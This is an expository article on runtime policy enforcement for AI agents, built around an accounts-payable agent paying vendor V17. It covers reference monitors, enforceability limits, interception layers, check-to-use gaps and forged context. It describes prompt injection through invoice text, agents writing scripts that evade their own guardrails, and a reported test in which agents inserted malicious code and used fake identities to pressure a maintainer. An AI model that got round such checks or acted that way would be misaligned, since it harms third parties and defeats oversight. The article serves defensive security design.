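# Limits of runtime policy enforcement for AI agents when context is missing or forged

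## How a runtime policy decides on an agent's action

A runtime policy is a set of executable rules applied when a program proposes an action. The rules allow the action, deny it, or escalate it, which means holding it until a person decides. Organisations use these policies to constrain AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan a task and carry it out by operating other software, for example to send email, query databases, install packages or pay bills. The protection a policy gives depends on where the surrounding software can stop the agent and what information that software has about the request when it applies the rules.

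The model at the centre of an agent can only produce text. To act on the outside world, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. For example, a call might name the payment tool and give the vendor as V17 and the amount as 8,400. Ordinary software around the model, called the agent framework, parses the call, checks that the arguments have the right types, and passes it to the payment service with any credentials the service requires. A runtime policy acts after the model has proposed the payment and before any money moves.

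*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that has mostly given up on relying only on rules written into the model's instructions, although that would be simpler. Microsoft and Cisco both offer products that check an agent's actions in a layer outside the model. A joint advisory from American and allied cybersecurity agencies recommends a fresh check at every call, even though a single check at startup would use fewer resources. A2AS, a framework that does keep its policies in the model's context, has a weakness that its designers call "security reasoning drift." The model interprets the rules inconsistently, so it sometimes complies with them only in part.

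An attacker can also deliberately distort the model's interpretation through prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A model receives its user's request and the documents it looks up as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. A sentence at the bottom of a supplier's emailed invoice can therefore act as a command to pay someone else. Prompt injection doesn't work on code that compares a vendor number with a list.

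### A payment to vendor V17

Suppose an agent works in a company's accounts-payable department, which pays suppliers' bills. An employee asks it to settle an invoice. The agent reads the invoice and proposes to pay vendor V17 8,400. Four rules apply, and each needs facts that somebody has to supply.

| Rule | What it requires | Attributes it reads | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer rule | The user the agent acts for must be a payer | The user's identity and role | The login service (identity) and the staff directory (role) |
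| Invoice rule | The payment must match an invoice the user asked to settle | The invoice's vendor and amount; the user's request | The accounts system (invoice) and the agent framework's record of the conversation (request) |
| Vendor rule | The vendor must not be under review | V17's review status | The vendor database, which the compliance team maintains |
| Approval rule | A human must approve once a session's payments pass 10,000 | The session's total so far; any approval already given | The payment software's running ledger (total) and the approval system (approval) |

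An attribute is one named fact, such as the user's role. A request's context is all the attributes the policy reads about it, including the vendor and the amount in the tool call, which the model wrote itself.

The approval rule counts the proposed payment towards the session's total. If earlier payments total *s*, the rule requires human approval for the 8,400 payment to V17 when *s* + 8,400 > 10,000, which means *s* is more than 1,600. The payment needs no approval at the start of a session. After an earlier payment of 2,000, the total would reach 10,400, so the policy escalates the payment to a human.

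The suppliers in the last column differ widely in how independent they are of the agent. The compliance team puts a vendor under review without the agent's involvement, but information about what the user asked for has to come from a conversation the agent took part in.

Security engineers call this attribute-based access control. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, define it as a method that determines authorisation by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment against policy. The subject is whoever makes the request, and the object is what they want to use. Older schemes use less information. An access control list names the people who may use a resource, and role-based control grants permissions by job. The payer rule would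 fit into a role-based scheme, but the vendor and approval rules would not, because a vendor's status and a session's running total change from one request to the next while the user's job stays the same.

### From interception to verdict

The usual names for the parts of such a system come from OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a policy language from an industry standards body. The enforcement point is the code that intercepts an action and can stop it. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns a verdict. An information point is a source of attribute values, such as the staff directory. A context handler sits between these parts, collecting attributes and translating between the application's format and the decision point's.

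Long before the payment to V17 is requested, an administrator writes the four rules and makes them available to the decision point. When the model writes its tool call for the payment, the enforcement point intercepts it before it reaches the payment service. The enforcement point sends the request to the context handler, perhaps with some attributes it already holds, such as the logged-in user's identity. The context handler puts the request in standard form and sends it to the decision point. While working through the rules, the decision point requests any other attributes it needs, such as V17's review status, which the context handler fetches from the vendor database. The decision point then evaluates the policy, and its decision goes back to the enforcement point, which either lets the call through to the payment service or refuses it.

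No step in this sequence requires the decision point to check whether an attribute is true. In XACML, a named attribute can identify the authority that issued it, but that field is optional. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that extends the same model to formats other than XML, also keeps the field optional. In its examples, a physician's request names the hospital's domain as the issuer of the physician's role, while a patient's request gives an email address with no issuer. Under the draft, the enforcement point itself may also be the source of an attribute, which is how the session total could reach the approval rule.

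XACML allows four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate when the evaluation runs into an error. Engines differ in how they handle a missing attribute. The patient's request in the ACAL draft ends in NotApplicable because the only rule permits anyone with an email address at the hospital's domain, and the patient's address is at another domain. The outcome then depends on the enforcement point, and one that denies by default will refuse the request.

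When several rules apply, the policy also needs a method for combining their results into one decision, and that decision depends on the method as much as on the rules. Suppose the payer rule in the payment policy returns Permit for any payer, and the invoice and vendor rules return Deny when their requirements fail. Under XACML's deny-overrides method, a single Deny outweighs any number of Permits, which is what the company wants. Under permit-overrides, the same rules would let any payer send money to a vendor under review.

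None of the four verdicts means "ask a person", but a policy can require this through an obligation, an instruction returned with the verdict that the enforcement point must carry out. For the approval rule, the decision point would return Permit with an obligation to obtain a manager's consent, and the enforcement point would get the consent before releasing the payment. OASIS requires a conforming enforcement point to deny access unless it understands and can discharge every obligation, so a payment system with no way to reach a manager blocks the payment. The standard doesn't define any obligations itself, so the people who write the policy and the people who build the enforcement point have to agree on what "obtain consent" means.

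AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built for agents, follows the same pattern with fewer parts. It intercepts each tool call after the agent framework has checked the call's format, and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. A logic engine outside the model evaluates these and returns a permission, a prohibition or a default denial. Any internal failure, such as a timeout or a missing rule, also produces a denial. AgenticRei handles messages between agents the same way. In preliminary measurements on a single machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it communication overhead, so speed is unlikely to be a reason not to check every call.

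AgenticRei handles obligations differently. The prototype lets a permitted action proceed, then gives the agent the text of the obligation along with the result. A separate component sets a deadline and raises an alarm if nobody fulfills the obligation. This works for the paper's example, in which an agent installs software and must then notify the head of security. It would not work for the approval rule, because the agent would learn that it needed a manager's consent only after it had paid V17.

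### The reference monitor

Most of this design is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user whom this defence could not stop, because he was authorised to use the system and could run his own programs on it. The panel concluded that whatever controls the execution of programs had to limit each program to the data and other programs that its user was authorised to access. An agent under prompt injection poses a similar problem because it holds valid credentials and may be following somebody else's instructions.

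The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the first two requirements.

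Anderson's example of failure was the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. If the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, it was far too large to analyze completely, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The system was not tamperproof either, since a number of teams had already broken in.

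Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed design principles, two of which apply directly to runtime policies. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. This restates, as a rule for designers, Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. Fail-safe defaults requires the system to deny any request that no rule permits. Suppose the accounts-payable agent acquires a new tool for issuing refunds and nobody writes a rule for it. A policy that lists forbidden actions would let the refunds through, whereas one that lists permitted actions would block them, and the company would find the gap when someone complained.

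A system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break its security guarantee. They are called "trusted" because everyone depends on them, whether or not they deserve it. For the payment policy, the trusted computing base includes the enforcement point, the decision point, the stored rules and the machines these run on. Designers put the check outside the model to keep the model out of this set, since nobody can analyse a large language model completely enough to meet Anderson's third requirement.

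The list also includes the sources of the facts that the policy software reads. If the staff directory wrongly records someone as a payer, the payer rule will pass them, and errors in the vendor database or the conversation record can cause similar mistakes. Attribute-based rules therefore conflict with Anderson's wish for a small mechanism. Each additional fact a rule reads lets the policy make finer distinctions, but it also adds a source whose errors can lead to a wrong decision. A decision point of a few thousand lines may be easy enough to verify, but the information it relies on comes from many of the company's systems.

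### Interception and accurate facts

Anderson stated that the reference monitor assumes positive identification of all users at all times, but left the means of identifying them outside the concept. The 1972 design therefore took the user's identity as given. The payment policy also takes several other facts as given.

The software computes *P*(*a*, *c*), the policy's verdict on an action *a* in the presented context *c*, which consists of the facts that reach the decision point. The true context *c\** consists of the actual facts, such as whether the user is a payer and whether V17 is under review. The company wants the payment to take effect only if *P*(*a*, *c\**) is "allow". If the rules are sound and the engine evaluates them correctly, two conditions are enough to ensure this. The payment can take effect only through an enforcement point that applies the verdict, and the presented context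 matches the true one on every attribute the rules use.

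## Enforcement points: a policy governs only the actions that reach it

A company can write perfect rules about paying vendors and still lose money if the agent can pay through a route that bypasses the enforcement point. Finding every such route is hard in practice. Even in theory, there are some rules that software cannot enforce just by watching a program and stopping it.

### What a monitor can enforce

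*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which policies can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program run and halt it before a forbidden step. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor are both monitors of this kind. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far and the next one, but no information about later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

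These limits restrict the policies the monitor can enforce. It has to judge each run alone, since it cannot compare one run with others that might have happened. A violation has to show up after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never halt the program. And nothing that happens later may excuse a violation, because the program might stop first. Computer scientists call a policy with these features a safety property, meaning a rule that some definite bad thing never happens. Formally, a set *G* of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside *G*, there is some *i* such that every continuation of σ[..*i*], the first *i* steps of σ, is also outside *G*. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

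The approval rule for V17 qualifies because a payment made without the required approval breaks the rule at an identifiable step, and no later step can undo the breach. Schneider models the monitor as a security automaton, a machine that updates its state at each step and halts the program when no legal transition is available. For the approval rule, the state is the running total and the approvals given so far.

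A runtime monitor can't enforce a rule that the company must eventually pay every valid invoice. However late a payment is, the agent might still make it at the next step, so no finite record proves a violation. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't force delivery because the seller can simply do nothing. Likewise, a runtime policy that stops an agent from paying the wrong vendor can't make it pay the right one.

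Prompt injection is a subtler problem. The company wants text planted in an invoice to have no influence on whom the agent pays, but the record of a single run can't show whether it did, because that depends on what the agent would have done with a different invoice. Schneider points out that monitors built to prevent such flows of information actually enforce a stricter policy. For example, the company could forbid payments to any new vendor once the agent has read an outside email. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the rule would also block payments to honest new suppliers.

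A policy must be a safety property to be enforceable, but that is not sufficient. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. An overrun is a definite bad event, but the monitor cannot stop the clock to prevent it. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this observation into the theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only-observable ones, which it can record but cannot stop. Only controllable actions can break an enforceable policy. A rule that bars logins for three time units after a failure passes this test, because the monitor can refuse the login even though it can't prevent the failure or the passing of time. A rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units fails, because the violation occurs when the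 clock ticks.

Whether the payment software can enforce the vendor rule depends on the rule's wording, because the software can observe the compliance team putting V17 under review but cannot prevent it. If the rule is "No payment may start while the vendor is under review", the software can enforce it by refusing the payment. If the rule is "No money may be in transit to a vendor under review", a review opened on the second day of a two-day bank transfer would break it, and no enforcement point in the payment software could refuse that step. The company would need a way to recall transfers, or a weaker rule.

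An action's category also depends on where the monitor is placed. A payment made through the payment tool is controllable, but if the agent's own code reaches the payment service by another route, the company may learn of the payment only from its bank statement. Basin and colleagues assume that a monitor can at least observe every action the policy mentions, which takes work to ensure in an agent system. Schneider made the same point about a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if its author has identified them all.

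### Four places to intercept an action

Designers can place a check between the model's tool call and its effect on the world. The check can run inside the agent's own process, at a separate tool gateway, in the operating system or on the network.

| Place | What the check can observe | What it misses | Could the agent's code alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | The tool call, its arguments and the conversation | What a tool does once it starts; code that never calls the check | Yes, if the agent can run code in that process |
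| Tool gateway | The tool's name, its arguments and the caller's credentials | What a tool does once it starts; actions that use no tool | Not directly, if the gateway runs as a separate service under its own account |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened and connections made, including those of child processes | The purpose of an action and the origin of its content | Only by compromising the kernel or gaining special privileges |
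| Network | Destinations, and the content of traffic it can decrypt | Actions on the local machine; whether data is suitable for an approved recipient | Not if it runs outside the agent's reach |

A check inside the agent's process is the easiest to add. Many agent frameworks let a developer register a function that runs before every tool call and has access to the whole conversation. However, this function runs with the agent's own permissions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that such guardrails amount to self-regulation, since nobody can audit, update or enforce them independently of the agent. An agent that can write and run code can in principle write code that avoids its own guardrails, even without hostile intent. For example, an agent that writes a small program to send email for convenience has created a channel that the rules for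 the email tool don't cover. In March 2026, the paper described this as an emerging concern because most agents in companies could not run code freely, but coding agents can and routinely do.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of commercial governance products. Its main example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents it governs. Zou and colleagues are arguing for an operating system they designed, so they have a reason to stress the weakness, but Microsoft itself describes the toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation." Moving the rules out of the model protects them from being misread by the model, but not from other code in the same process.

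A tool gateway is a separate service that receives each call and forwards it only if the policy allows. It receives information close to what the company's rules cover: the payment tool, the vendor (V17) and the amount (8,400). But it has no information about what a tool does after the call goes through. This hardly matters for a payment tool that makes one payment and stops, but it matters a great deal for a tool that runs programs, because the call may name only a script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script, written earlier by the agent, that commits a change to a project's code. A gateway rule about commits would not apply, because the call does not mention a commit.

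Credentials can partly offset this weakness. If only the gateway holds the key to the payment service, the service will reject requests from code that bypasses the gateway. The company then has to protect one key, which is easier than listing everything a script might do. This fails if the agent's machine also has a copy of the key, perhaps in a forgotten configuration file.

The operating system's kernel handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or use the network. A check there also covers indirect routes, since a script's child processes have to make the same requests. But these requests don't show the purpose of an action. A payment to V17 appears only as a program sending data to an address. Zou and colleagues list several agent failures that break no rule at this level. A malicious instruction inside a tool's response is well-formed data. A permitted write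 to a file looks the same whether or not its content came from a memory entry that an attacker had corrupted. When an agent hands a task to another agent with wider powers, it looks like one process communicating with another.

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose putting the check on the network. In their design, each agent has a sidecar, a companion program that intercepts its messages and outside calls and can allow, redact or deny them, or ask the user to approve. The sidecar gets its rules from a control plane that the agent can't reach. They take the principle of complete mediation from earlier network research. They acknowledge that fixed rules about connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but can't stop it from oversharing with an approved one. This limit is serious in the payment example, because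 if a fraudster's account is reachable through the same payment service as V17's, the destination is correct and only the content of the request is wrong. The sidecar therefore has to read and interpret requests, much as a tool gateway does, and Tran and colleagues add a semantic engine for cases that depend on context. Their paper is a proposal with a reference design, so there are no measurements of how often that engine would be right.

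The layers work better together. Schneider showed that when several monitors watch the same program, the combined policy is the conjunction of their separate policies, so an action has to satisfy all of them. The company could have the gateway check payments by vendor and amount, and use the operating system or the network to block any connection to the payment service that doesn't come from the gateway. The lower layer then ensures that every payment goes through the gateway, without having to interpret the payments itself.

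### How many real policies need the operating system

Zheng and colleagues measured what share of developers' instructions to their agents needs each kind of check. They collected 64 popular software projects that contain instruction files for coding agents, using the versions from 23 May 2026. The files held 2,116 separate statements, of which 1,361 were policies, meaning that they require, forbid or set conditions on the agent's actions. The rest described the project. The researchers then sorted each policy by the least demanding kind of check that could decide it.

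| What a check would need | Typical policy | Share of the 1,361 policies |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about reasoning, communication or style | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| The contents of a file | Prefer one way of declaring variables | 38% |
| A single command, file access or connection | Never push changes straight to the main branch | 29% |
| A record of earlier events | Run all the tests before committing | 16% |

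By the paper's own definition, the operating system can enforce 45% of policies, the sum of the last two rows. The paper's headline figure of 83% "system-observable" policies excludes only the 17% about reasoning and style. It therefore includes the 38% that depend on the contents of files, which ActPlane, the enforcement system that the researchers built, doesn't inspect. Even 45% overstates how often a project needs the operating system, since a tool gateway could decide many of these cases when the agent issues the command directly. The operating system becomes necessary when the command runs inside a script or another program.

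Only a minority of the policies depend on earlier events, but 81% of the projects have at least one that does. These policies include rules about order, such as testing before committing, and rules about where data may go, such as keeping the contents of a password file off the network. A check that looks at one event at a time can't evaluate them, whichever layer it runs in. Language-model agents first sorted the statements, and people reviewed a sample of 100. All the projects are software projects, so the proportions may be quite different in accounts payable.

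ActPlane runs its checks inside the kernel. It labels processes, files and network connections, and passes a label on whenever one of these influences another. A rule can therefore depend on earlier events. For example, it can block any commit that doesn't follow a successful test run, even if the agent makes the commit through a chain of three programs. On a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues derived from their own study, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives, which included filters on prompts and on tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%. In a separate test on 361 personal-assistant tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviours that occurred without it. However, a rule about one named program doesn't cover a different program that does the same job, although that program's file and network activity remains visible.

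The study also found that the operating system usually lacks the facts it would need to enforce a policy. Only 26.4% of the system-observable policies state the commands and paths they apply to. Another 64.2% depend on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs "the tests", and 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has given permission. Among policies that depend on earlier events, 95% need knowledge of the project or the task. ActPlane therefore lets the agent write the detailed rules, since the agent has information about both.

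Zheng and colleagues let the agent write some of its own constraints, but only to restrict itself further. A privileged process loads the most important rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken them afterwards. If an attacker controls the agent while it writes its additions, those additions may be worthless, but the rules loaded earlier still hold. The guarantee therefore covers only the rules that someone wrote in advance, without knowing the task. The agent's additions serve to help an agent that is trying to comply.

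### Stopping an action or finding out later

Even when a boundary holds, an agent can take unsanctioned actions through a channel that the boundary permits. This happened in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

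In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

None of the agents broke out of their virtual machines or tried to. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. The isolation of AISI's other systems worked as designed, but the internet connection had no check that could distinguish downloading a tool from deceiving a stranger.

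AISI attributes part of the behaviour to the set-up. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope, and the instructions did not rule out using the internet in this way. The institute also can't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. The one-in-five figure is therefore poor evidence about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but much better evidence about enforcement, because the agents' actions reached the public internet whatever they believed.

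The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network and raised an alert, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The response was fast, but it came after the agents had acted. In Basin and colleagues' terms, AISI's monitoring could observe these actions but not control them. The institute now plans finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, which would make some actions controllable. A list of permitted sites would not be enough on its own, because GitHub, where the malicious code appeared, is also a normal place to download tools.

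A policy can prevent harm only if it runs before the action and has the information needed to recognise the harm at that point. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function that takes the agent's identity, the path of steps it has taken so far, its proposed action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path. Instructions in a prompt make some paths more likely than others but don't evaluate them. The paper presents a conceptual framework without experiments. In its examples, reading a confidential database may be fine, and so may emailing a client, but an email sent after the agent has read the database may be a leak. The last moment to prevent that leak is when the agent proposes the email.

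By the time the email is checked, the earlier steps have already happened. If reading the database was itself the violation, perhaps because an information barrier should have kept this agent from reading it, then the check can report the breach but can't undo it. Kaptein and colleagues raise the same problem with human approval. A manager who approves a payment is judging that payment, and the steps that led to it may include something the manager would have refused. Detection is still useful when somebody can reverse the damage. A team can usually undo a bad change to its code, but it may not be able to recover money sent abroad.

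Schneider's monitor halts the program when it refuses an action, but most runtime policies return an error and let the agent carry on. ActPlane also tells the agent what it did wrong, for instance that it has to run the tests first. This helps a cooperative agent finish its work, but the refusal also becomes new input to a system that is looking for another way to reach its goal. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. Partial coverage is therefore worse than it looks, because the agent's attempts may shift towards routes the policy doesn't cover.

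### When the payment changes after the check

Even when every payment passes through the enforcement point, the payment the policy approves may differ from the one the payment service sends. Suppose the policy approves 8,400 for V17, but someone changes the bank account on V17's record before the payment service sends the money. The approval was correct at the time, yet the money goes to the wrong account. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

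The problem is old. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes years of work on Janus, a tool that confined untrusted programs by intercepting their system calls (requests to the kernel). Janus checked requests in one place and the kernel carried them out in another. If another process changed something between the two steps, the kernel could grant an access that Janus had never approved.

Part of the remedy was to copy a request's arguments into protected memory before checking them, and to make the kernel use that same copy. This took about a quarter of the code in Janus's kernel module, which was under 2,000 lines. But copying protects only the arguments. A file name can stay the same while the file it refers to changes, and Garfinkel describes several plausible fixes that failed one after another. Similarly, in the V17 payment, the bank account linked to the vendor number changes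 while the number in the call stays the same.

Janus also kept its own record of each program's network connections, which could come to differ from the kernel's. Experienced Unix programmers had written that code and several other people had reviewed it, yet the mistake remained for years, until a rewrite. Garfinkel advised keeping as little duplicate state as possible and querying the kernel directly. For the approval rule, that means reading the session's total from the payment service's ledger at the time of the decision. If the policy software keeps a separate total, that total will be wrong as soon as one payment bypasses the software.

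Agents built on language models widen the interval because the model reasons between tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 realistic tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and found that 56 had at least one point where an agent reads something and later acts as if it hadn't changed. These were opportunities for attack, not successful attacks, and the checks were the agent's own rather than a policy engine's.

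The three remedies had mixed results. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic detector, which worked only from descriptions of the tools, caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Fusing two tools into one, which removes the model's reasoning step between the check and the action, worked much better and cut the average interval between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in one environment. With all three remedies together, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three on 66 tasks. The experiments used GPT-4o, a model well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. A stronger model may plan more carefully, but a vendor's record can still change between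 the model's check and its action.

The gap can also open within a single step. *Mind the Gap* looks at changes between tool calls, while *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines agents that operate a web browser. The agent looks at a page and picks a button, but the page changes before the click registers, so the click does something else. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, reports that researchers found this race condition to be common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents and many real websites. The review found only two papers on check-to-use gaps in agents, *Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents*.

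For a payment, the most direct remedy is to tie the verdict to one exact call. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies how this could work. The software first writes out the action in full. For V17 that would mean including the actual account number as well as the vendor number, the amount and the invoice. The decision point evaluates that complete version. If it allows the payment, a trusted component issues a grant that covers only this action, works once and can expire. Before the money moves, the payment side checks that the grant is unused, that it matches the payment and that the conditions behind the decision still hold. If the account number has changed, the grant no longer matches and the policy has to decide again. A manager's approval works the same way, so consent to pay one account can't be used for another.

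The decision point computes the policy function *P*(*a*, *c*) before the payment takes effect. Binding the verdict to the call guarantees that the action *a* is the same at both times, but the facts can still change, so the design needs the second check of the conditions. If the compliance team puts V17 under review after the approval, the call is unchanged and only a fresh reading of V17's status will catch the problem. Even then, a very short interval remains between the last check and the payment, unless the payment software performs both as one indivisible operation.

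Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company in Chengdu, tested a small implementation for financial transfers. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. This is good evidence that the single-use rule works in their prototype, which keeps its grants in the memory of one program. A payment system spread over many machines would be a harder test. They state that their design doesn't establish complete mediation, so the company making the payments still has to make sure that the payment service accepts no payment without a grant. The design also doesn't establish that the evidence behind a decision is true. If V17's record already held a fraudster's account number when the manager approved the payment, the grant will match and the money will go to the fraudster.

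## Why a correct policy gives wrong decisions on wrong facts

If a fraudster's account number is already on V17's record, neither complete mediation nor a matching grant stops the money from going to him. This is true even if the rules are exactly the ones the company wanted and the engine evaluates them perfectly.

### Two payments with the same record

Better rules can't fix this in general. The argument has three premises:

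1. A policy's verdict depends only on the proposed action and the presented context.
2. Two situations can differ in the world and still present the same action and the same context.
3. In some of these pairs, the company wants one action allowed and the other denied.

Any fixed policy therefore gives the wrong verdict in at least one of the two situations. The premise about verdicts restates the definition of *P*(*a*, *c*). It still holds for an engine that looks up extra facts while it works, because those facts become part of *c*.

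The other two premises are claims about the world, and two possible payments to V17 are enough to support them. In the honest case, V17 has changed banks and emails the accounts department to ask it to update V17's record. In the fraudulent case, a thief who has taken over V17's email account sends the same message. In both cases, a clerk updates the record, and a week later the agent proposes to pay V17's latest invoice.

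| Fact | Honest case | Fraudulent case | Does it reach the decision point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's role | Payer | Payer | Yes |
| Invoice | V17, for 8,400 | V17, for 8,400 | Yes |
| Vendor's status | Not under review | Not under review | Yes |
| Session's total so far | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Account on V17's record | Changed a week ago | Changed a week ago | Yes |
| Owner of that account | V17 | The thief | No |

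Random decisions don't help either. Suppose the policy allows this payment with probability *p*, denies it with probability *q* and escalates it with probability *r*, where *p* + *q* + *r* = 1. These probabilities are the same in the honest and fraudulent cases because the inputs are the same. The chance of a wrong verdict is 1 − *p* in the honest case and 1 − *q* in the fraudulent one. These add up to 2 − *p* − *q* = 1 + *r*, which is never less than one. For example, a policy that denies 30% of these payments at random and allows the rest will deny 30% of the honest payments and allow 70% of the fraudulent ones. Similarly, *Step-Zero Attack* (2026) proves that a guard that checks an agent's commands, whether fixed or randomised, blocks two cases equally often if its inputs are identical.

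This calculation counts escalation as an error in both cases, which is harsh because escalation can be the best choice if the person has a fact that the policy lacks. For example, a manager who phones V17 on the number in an old contract will discover the fraud. But if the manager approves after looking only at the same record, the decision uses no more information than the policy had.

Fraudulent payments usually differ somewhat from honest ones. Suppose 80% of frauds follow a recent change of account, but only 5% of honest payments do. A rule that blocks payments after a recent change then misses 20% of the frauds and blocks 5% of the honest payments. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to this trade-off. For any share of honest actions that the company is willing to block, the lemma gives the lowest possible share of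 bad ones that get through. The best rule blocks payments whose records are most over-represented among frauds compared with honest payments. Improving on that rule requires a more informative record.

### Five ways for a fact to be wrong

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No value reaches the decision point | The vendor database times out, so V17's review status is blank |
| Outdated | The value was right once but no longer is | Compliance opened a review at nine this morning, but the engine uses last night's copy |
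| Ambiguous | The value fits more than one state of the world | The invoice names "Northgate", and the company has two vendors called that |
| Mistaken | A person or program recorded a wrong value by accident | A clerk puts V71 under review instead of V17 |
| Forged | Somebody made the value false on purpose | A thief gets his own account number onto V17's record |

A policy engine can always detect a missing fact, because a blank looks different from a value. It can detect an outdated fact if the value has a reliable date. It cannot detect a mistaken or forged fact from the value alone, because these values have the same form as true ones.

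Security tools such as digital signatures can often establish that a value is authentic, meaning that the named source issued it and nobody has altered it since, but they don't establish that it is true. If the compliance team signs a statement that V17 is not under review when it meant to write V71, the statement is authentic but false. The thief's change to V17's record is also authentic in a sense, because a real clerk with the right permissions made it. Conversely, an unsigned email from a stranger may give V17's correct account number.

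The design of *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks the origins of an agent's data, distinguishes a claim that someone approved an action from an approval event in the surrounding software. The words "approved by the finance director" in V17's invoice are only a claim, whereas an entry in the approval system is an event. *AGATE* also distinguishes the result a tool reports from the tool's actual effect. A payment tool may return "paid" for a transfer that the bank later rejects, and a policy that relies on that result will then add 8,400 to the session's total even though the money never left the account.

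Protecting the rules from attackers doesn't protect the facts they are applied to. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes the policy for each task using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an invoice can't change the rules. The rules may still have to evaluate data that an attacker supplied, and the design allows this because such data can't alter the criteria. Suppose the rule is to pay only the account on the vendor's record. An attacker who puts their own account on that record will receive the payment, even though the rule hasn't changed.

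### How many bad approvals wrong facts can cause

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give an upper limit on the damage. Written with the presented context *c* and the true context *c\**, it is:

Pr(unsafe approval) ≤ Pr(*c* ≠ *c\**) + Pr(unsafe approval | *c* = *c\**)

The context term, Pr(*c* ≠ *c\**), is the chance that the policy gets a wrong context. The engine term is the chance of an unsafe approval when the context is right. The limit holds because every unsafe approval happens with either a wrong context or a right one. The first kind can't be more common than wrong contexts themselves, and the engine term is an upper limit on the second.

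Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day and the context is wrong for 2% of them. Even a flawless policy engine could approve up to 200 unsafe actions a day on average. If the engine also erred on one in a thousand actions with correct context, that limit would rise to about 210. In this example, halving the wrong contexts would lower the limit by about 100, compared with about 10 for perfecting the engine.

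The actual number of unsafe approvals should be much lower than 200, because many wrong facts don't cause one. The payment may be legitimate anyway, or the error may lead to a needless denial. If one wrong context in 20 hides a reason to refuse, the company makes 10 unsafe approvals a day.

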